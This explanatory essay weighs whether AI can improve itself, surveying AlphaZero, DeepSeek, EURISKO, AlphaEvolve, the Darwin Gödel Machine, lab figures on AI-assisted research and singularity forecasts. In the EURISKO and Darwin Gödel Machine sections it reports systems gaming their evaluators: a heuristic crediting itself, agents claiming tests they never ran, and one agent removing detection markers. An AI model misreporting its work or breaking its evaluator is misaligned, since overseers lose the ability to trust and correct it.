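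GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the main experiment. This fixed, good-quality collection protected the later models even though machines had produced it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned from human writing, so the stories still depended indirectly on people.

The experiment shows that models can avoid getting worse, not that they can improve on their own output. Avoiding decline isn't enough for a singularity. But Ilia Shumailov, who led the study of collapse, told Gizmodo that the problem comes from "indiscriminate training on synthetic data". The result could be different if something sorts the good output from the bad.

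### Training against automatic checks

Suppose a model gets 30 percent of a set of mathematics problems right, and a program checks every attempt against an answer key and discards those with wrong answers. The check adds information about which answers are right, and the remaining attempts are much better than the model's average output, so the next model can learn from them and improve.

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, is the classic case of AI improving without new material from people. A successor to AlphaGo Zero, it played chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It started with the rules and random moves. A neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The training program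 then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the actual result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero eventually beat leading programs in all three games.

Lanier's word "mash-up" does not describe AlphaZero, which learned without human games. AlphaZero fits a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". As the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) summarises it in *Human-Pilled*, general methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human expertise. Language models fit the pattern less neatly because, although their training method is general, developers scaled it up by training on more and more human writing.

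In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far automatic checks could take a language model. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it took a model that had already learned from ordinary text and gave it problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. A program scored each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on tests. For every problem the model produced a group of attempts, and the training program compared each score with the others:

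advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. These advantages determine how strongly the training program shifts the model's weights towards or away from each attempt. R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, although DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions to imitate in this stage. DeepSeek did use some worked solutions to train the finished R1, partly because R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed languages.

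When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and DeepSeek relied on problems that people had written.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed this need as well. One model both invents programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answer. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, then predicts the output. The reward for inventing a task is 1 minus the success rate at solving it, or zero if every attempt fails. A task solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns nothing, so the tasks get harder as the model improves. Zhao and colleagues reported that a model with 7 billion weights did slightly better on average in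 programming and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

But both of these language models were first trained on human text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found signs that this initial training limits which problems a model can later solve. Models that had then trained against checks beat the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, the originals caught up and solved more of the problems. A model that solves a problem only 2 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On this evidence, training against checks mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, and did not enable them to solve new ones.

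This is the best evidence I know of for the prediction people draw from Lanier.

The limit set by a model's starting point may still not stop self-improvement, because making rare successes common can matter a great deal. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 2 percent of the time, it needs about 300 million attempts to complete all five. At 80 percent a step, it succeeds about one time in three. AlphaZero, which started with random moves, also shows that the starting point does not limit every method.

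Automatic checks are useful outside contests too. Agents used a test suite to guide their translation of Bun's code. The suite was not used to train a model, but a task that a program can score in this way can also serve as training material.

### Where people still have to judge

A check covers only what it tests. The translated Bun passed all its tests but still had faults. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, but it can't determine whether the theorem is interesting or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

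Much work has no reliable automatic check. No program can settle whether an essay is persuasive, whether a translation keeps the tone of the original or whether legal advice suits the client. Developers usually ask people to compare several outputs, then train a second model to predict which ones people would prefer. This applies limited human judgement to many more examples, but a model in training can drift towards outputs that score well and that people would dislike. DeepSeek used predicted preferences to make R1 more helpful in general, but kept them out of R1-Zero's training because of this risk.

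A model needs information from outside itself to keep improving, but people are only one source of it. The rules of a game, a Python interpreter and a chemical reaction can all supply some. In the natural sciences, an experiment can show that an idea is wrong without relying on anyone's opinion, though it may take months and require a laboratory.

AI research falls somewhere in between. A program can measure how fast a model trains or how well it predicts text, and an AI system could work on improving those numbers for a long time without new material from people. Judging whether a test measures the right ability, or whether a research question is worth the computing power, is much harder to automate. This fits what Cunningham and colleagues expect, which is that AI will speed up progress most where results are easy to check.

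### Tracing and paying contributors

Lanier proposes "data dignity", under which developers would trace each output to the people whose work influenced it most, credit them, and in some versions pay them. He told Eagleman that a chatbot asked for a Christmas card could also list its top twelve sources. Payment would encourage people to make what models lack, such as his virtual worlds. If a shortage of human material is holding AI back in fields without automatic checks, data dignity could speed up AI's progress there and give people a continuing part in it.

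Tracing a picture's influence on a model's output is difficult, however. One way to define that influence is by how much the output would change if the developer left the picture out of the training material. With a million similar pictures of cats, leaving out any one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero, even though the model could not draw a cat if it had none of them. Lanier acknowledges that a million people are interchangeable in such a case, and says the system would have to measure this as well as influence.

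Training against automatic checks makes tracing even harder. If a model learned to solve a problem by practising on tasks it generated itself, the most influential examples may be ones nobody wrote. The people who wrote the original text, the programming language and the checks would still have contributed, and Lanier could reasonably call the result a collaboration with them. But the model might keep improving at that kind of task without any further contribution from them.

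## What AI has so far done to improve AI

AI research includes many tasks that a program can score, such as making code run faster without changing its results. People have given machines such tasks since the 1970s, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research their models do.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started with the Automated Mathematician, which made small changes to short programs and treated each result as a possible mathematical concept. For example, a program that compared the lengths of two lists represented the idea of equal numbers. Hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined which programs it changed next. Lenat had written them for elementary mathematics, and they stayed the same however far the work moved beyond it.

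In 1976 he began a successor, EURISKO, which could also work on its own heuristics. It stored each heuristic as a record, with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how useful it had been. One heuristic could therefore alter another, or itself, for instance by narrowing when it applied. EURISKO then tried the new heuristic and rated it by the results.

Lenat's program EURISKO produced nothing of value for its first five years. In 1981, Lenat entered it in a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO simulated battles each night, and Lenat reviewed the results each morning. It settled on a fleet of many small, slow, heavily armoured ships and won. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and it won again. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and thought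 that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

EURISKO's ratings were easy to corrupt. One heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules that had contributed to valuable discoveries. The larger problem was that Lenat had to encode each new subject in detail before EURISKO could do anything with it. This took so much effort that he turned to Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use. EURISKO changed its own methods, but the changes never reduced its need for Lenat's help, so its improvements did not build on one another.

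### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change is useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. Its utility function scores how well things are going by the user's standards. A search program looks for new code, along with a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching for something better. The option to keep searching includes every later change the machine might find, so Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best possible one, rather than a small gain that blocks a larger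 one. As he notes in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), a justified rewrite may even destroy the search program.

Nobody has a practical way to meet this condition. Researchers mostly learn what makes an AI system better by experiment. They find out whether a new training method works by training a network with it, and they have no axioms from which to derive the answer. The search for a proof would also take far too long. Schmidhuber suggests a variant of Levin's universal search, which runs all candidate programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. Suppose the right program is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen characters of text, and needs one second of running time to produce its proof. Its share of the time would be so small that it would finish after 2<sup>100</sup> seconds, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

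According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version could not be built until language-model agents arrived. Their designers then replaced the proof with a test, which is far easier to carry out but can only show that a change helped on the tasks tested.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the same basic loop:

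1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The correct programs with the best scores enter the database, and the loop returns to the second step.

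AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, for instance by developing several populations of programs separately, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. The goal, the evaluator and the language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the programs improve but the model proposing the changes does not become more capable.

Even so, some of the programs matter to AI development. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents in science, lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also improved one of the kernels (small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip) used to train Gemini. It made the kernel 23 percent faster, which cut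 Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

Gemini is also the language model inside AlphaEvolve, so a model had helped to train its successor, which is a weak form of self-improvement. A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so if total training time fell by only 1 percent, this kernel must have accounted for about 5 percent of it. If AlphaEvolve found another saving of 1 percent for every new Gemini, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

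People also do more than the list of steps suggests. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians' work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system should reward before AlphaEvolve reached valid solutions. They often could not specify the problem properly until they had seen what it did with a worse specification.

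### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Zhang and colleagues applied a similar method to the agent that does the improving. They began with a simple coding agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files.

In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model analyses records of tasks the parent failed and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive only if it works and can still edit code. An agent that scores worse than its parent can stay, because a change that looks useless at first may lead to a better agent a few generations later.

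After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose between them. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, the results were worse. This is modest evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, which Good's argument requires.

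The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never changed. The system's gains all came from using the same model better, and there must be some limit to that. New models have raised scores on SWE-bench further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI research at the company, reports that scores rose from low single digits to the top of the scale in two years.

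Zhang and colleagues also ran into EURISKO's problem with ratings. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. The researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers in the agents' output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A self-improving system can raise its score by breaking its evaluator, which is one reason to prevent it from changing the evaluator.

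*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Its designers distinguish skill at programming from skill at producing better programmers, whereas Chalmers assumed that the two rise in proportion.

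### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI companies can use their models in every part of model development, including training new weights. Nearly all the figures on how much this helps come from the companies themselves, which sell the models and choose what to measure.

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is based on lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is conservative in one respect, because the rest includes lines that other software generated automatically. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

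Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers measure the speed of the finished code, not how long Claude worked on it. They also depend heavily on how slow the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading them as a speedup of real training. They do show that models have become much better at this task.

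Anthropic also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the distance between two results the agents covered:

gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The experiment measured progress in closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

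The ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions, each just before a researcher took an unhelpful direction, and asked models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. This comparison favoured the models, since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

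In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, according to which Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour in the research organization, including any time they spent on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

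Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of compute had grown too.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the AI companies, gave agents open-ended research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are very few, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, the result agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI say, that their own models are much better at carrying out research than at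 deciding what research is worth doing.

### How a 52-fold speedup can make little difference

Suppose a step takes a share p of the total time of a project, and a new tool makes that step s times as fast. The other steps take as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the step takes 20 percent of a project's time, making it 52 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.24. Removing the step gives only 1.25, because the other 80 percent of the time remains.

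| Share of the time the step takes | Step 4 times as fast | Step 52 times as fast | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

When AI speeds up only a small share of the work, the overall pace is almost the same whether the tool is 52 times as fast or infinitely fast. The pace depends much more on how many of the steps AI can speed up. To double it, AI would have to cut the total time the work takes by at least half.

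Anthropic's 80 percent does not belong in the formula, because it is a share of the lines of code and does not measure time. Some of the code would also not exist without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, so nobody would have done it without Claude. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of a researcher's time.

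The Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists the remaining work as theory, coding, the systems that scale up small models, the search for training data and safety checks. An AI may soon write all the code, but it may be some time before one can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Anthropic has found that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and Demirer and colleagues found bottlenecks later on the way from code to finished products. Anthropic now has Claude review every change as well. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

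Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same. But researchers who can get code written in minutes may plan their work differently, trying ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build. The formula is therefore a good guide soon after a tool arrives, but becomes less reliable once people have reorganised their work around it.

### Naam's case against a runaway

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that, on current data, the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He says that real research is harder than benchmarks, that AI's help brings sharply diminishing returns despite the impressive figures, and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Writing in September, he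 also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

Naam's estimate puts the strength of the loop between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where a loop of strength 1 sustains itself. One unit of improvement from outside, such as a researcher's new idea, then leads to a further 0.1 to 0.2 units through better AI, which lead to 0.01 to 0.04 more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the loop, or 1.11 to 1.25 units. AI would therefore add 11 to 25 percent to what people achieve, and the effect would not grow without limit.

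The upper value matches one version of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each additional point of AI capability raised research productivity by 3 percent, when 15 percent was needed. Their other assumptions gave much stronger feedback loops. Naam himself asks for better data and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

### Has the overall pace changed?

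*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to something like faster growth in compute. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report that accompanies the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in the same card.

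Better evidence came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment based on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

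Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's broader estimate that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had risen to about 1.9 times its earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. These central estimates imply that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The models still mostly worked as assistants to researchers, and METR did not find that they could make the most important contributions on their own.

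If this is right, Naam was wrong to say that progress was not accelerating, at least at Anthropic. He could hardly have known, because the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had given a speedup of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models.

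The index may exaggerate AI's progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. METR also thinks that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration. That matters for Anthropic's threshold, which compares the current rate of progress with the fastest earlier rate.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his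 own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted report, argues that AI must have sped up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress in AI comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve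 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range from 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute, so labour must rise by the square of the required gain, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the present gain in labour at about 10 times, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day.

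This is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The agreement adds little support, because METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and individual gains do not add up to a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly for the small sample and the framing of the questions.

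Cotra's reasoning also bears on the dispute over compute. Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate implied that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. That is hard to defend if AI has made algorithms improve two or three times as fast, unless Anthropic also devoted much more compute to experiments. Outsiders can't tell whether it did because of the redactions.

A tenfold gain in labour would still not prove that the loop sustains itself. On Cotra's assumption, it would raise research effort by a factor of 3.2. To meet the threshold of 15 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues use, that gain would have to come within about eight points of capability, but Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As with the earlier estimate, though, the recent gain per point could be above the threshold even if the average is below it. METR saw no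 sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

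## Predicted dates and the curves behind them

METR's judgement about bottlenecks covered only the next 12 months, but people who predict the singularity usually look decades ahead and often have different events in mind. In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by those dates and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. That wording allows for a catastrophe to come first, so he was claiming less than the dates suggest.

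In his manifesto, Lanier attached a date of about 2020 to Kurzweil's view. Kurzweil rejected it and gave separate dates for three events. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. The singularity, which he defined here as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the purely biological kind, might come in 2040 or 2050. By 2005 he had settled on 2045 for the singularity and 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

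According to a 2014 post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, which cites a Vanity Fair article by Kurt Andersen, Lanier thought humanlike machines were likely by around 2100. If this third-hand report is accurate, he and Kurzweil agreed that such machines would probably come but disagreed by about seventy years on when.

| Who, and when | Date | What should happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power |
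| Moravec, 1988 | 2030 | A personal computer does so |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2010 | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence exists |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2020 | $1,000 of hardware can emulate a brain |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | around 2030 | The software for human-level intelligence exists |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2040–2050 | Nonbiological intelligence dominates |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | A machine passes the Turing test |
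| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | The singularity |
| Lanier, as reported in 2014 | around 2100 | Humanlike machines exist |

Even the hardware dates are hard to score, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ. In 2020, a $700 graphics card could do about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second. Moravec estimated in 1988 that matching a brain takes about 10<sup>13</sup>, so by his measure cheap hardware reached that level roughly ten years earlier than he predicted. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate was 10<sup>16</sup>, which would make the same card about 300 times too slow.

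In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whenever that was. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed. This poor record is a good reason to give little weight to a date that rests on expertise alone, though published predictions are not a random sample of opinion, and past failures don't mean that human-level AI will never arrive. Kurzweil has at least kept his dates fixed, repeating both 2029 and 2045 in a 2024 book.

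### Do the curves mean anything?

Kurzweil would say that his dates come from data. Lanier heard him present it in Atlanta in 2000, in a slide show of exponential curves that Kurzweil called a countdown to the singularity. One curve traced computing from the first mechanical calculators through five technologies, the latest of which was the silicon chip. Another ran from the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major groups of animals appeared, to modern inventions.

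Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. He gave the example of a pessimist who starts with Sputnik, continues through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and concludes that space exploration is winding down. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way, and didn't think the extrapolation meant anything. Rocket launches have since reached record numbers, so he was right about that example.

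He also argued that real trends stop. Dinosaurs grew larger, perhaps in an arms race, and he imagined a dinosaur with Kurzweil's outlook expecting its descendants to touch the moon. According to Lanier, Time magazine predicted in 1966 that automation would free all Americans from work by 2000 and that each would receive a stipend worth $30,000 to $40,000 in the money of the day. Technology and productivity did keep improving exponentially, but people still had to work. Lanier suggested several reasons, including public rejection of nuclear power, unequal distribution of wealth, and laws and habits built around work. The Time forecast is his most useful example because the forecasters extended the productivity trend correctly but were wrong to assume that a social change would follow from it.

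Lanier's third example is from his childhood. Anyone in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and women's liberation on a graph and concluded that moral progress was accelerating towards a singularity in about 1969, when Lanier was nine. He still wants to believe that moral progress is real, but he remembers how depressed people were when the singularity didn't come.

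Kurzweil replied, correctly, that one mistaken magazine forecast does not discredit every study of trends. He also said that the dinosaurs are a bad comparison, because a larger body may or may not help an animal, whereas a cheaper and faster computer is always an advantage. This explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but it doesn't show that they will always succeed. Lanier's point was that the dinosaurs ran into limits on their size despite strong competition to grow larger.

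Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen his points by saying that the trend only became clearer as he added more machines, and he asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because price and speed are measurable and nobody has to decide which machines were important. But someone has to choose the milestones in the history of life. Suppose a historian lists one event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so history seems to speed up as it approaches the present. A historian who made the same kind of list in 1900 would have found history speeding up as it approached 1900.

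Kurzweil's main defence was that exponential growth comes from a succession of technologies, none of which improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, and as one levels off, the pressure to find another increases. Transistors, for example, replaced vacuum tubes when tubes could shrink no further. He expected flat silicon chips to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional computing to take over.

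A chain of technologies sustains exponential growth only if new ones keep arriving on time. Suppose each technology improves computing tenfold before it levels off. If a new one arrives every ten years, computing improves ten-million-fold in 70 years. If the first takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40, it improves a thousandfold in the same period. Five computing technologies did arrive in time, but that is little evidence that a sixth will, and no evidence that software or scientific discovery forms a similar chain.

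Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows S-curves, and that the pace of change does too. If an exponential is fitted to the milestones, future ones come ever closer together, but if an S-curve is fitted to the same list, the pace of change is already near its peak and later milestones come further and further apart. Modis's S-curve has the same problem as Kurzweil's exponential, because both are fitted to milestones that people chose.

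In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expects machines to reach the human level but sees no reason why it should be a tipping point. Charts of progress often mark that level with a line, as though something must happen when the curve crosses it. Like Chalmers, Walsh separates speed from intelligence, and he argues that a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. I. J. Good's argument gives one reason to treat the human level in AI research as special, but it doesn't answer Walsh's objection for most other abilities.

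### The population that was going to reach infinity

A curve can fit two thousand years of data, have a plausible cause, predict the next thirty years well, and still be wrong. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in Science titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began by asking why the human population had not levelled off as a population of fruit flies in a bottle does. Flies compete for limited food, but people communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive and grow at a higher percentage rate.

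The three authors fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and got

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left is cut in half. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity when t is 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. The typical gap between the formula and the data was about 7 percent. By the authors' reckoning, Napoleon could have used the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 30 years.

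The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was 5.5 years in either direction. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe people would multiply to infinity. He used the equation to draw attention to the speed of population growth, and the paper ended by calling for a way to control it.

Here is what the formula gives for the middle of each year, and for October 2026, next to the actual population:

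| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.56 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.76 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

Some readers wrote to Science to call the article ridiculous, but for a long time the formula's predictions were more accurate than the experts'. The economist Javier Birchenall says in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) that hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Stuart Umpleby's list of writing on the subject includes a 1975 article titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and a 1987 one titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table shows that the population was ahead of schedule in 1987. It didn't fall behind until about 1993,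 according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

Population growth fell behind the formula before the population total did. Between 1974 and 1987 the formula called for an increase of 33 percent, but the population grew by 25 percent. The total stayed above the curve only because it had started above it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says that the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just as the paper came out, though nobody knew it then.

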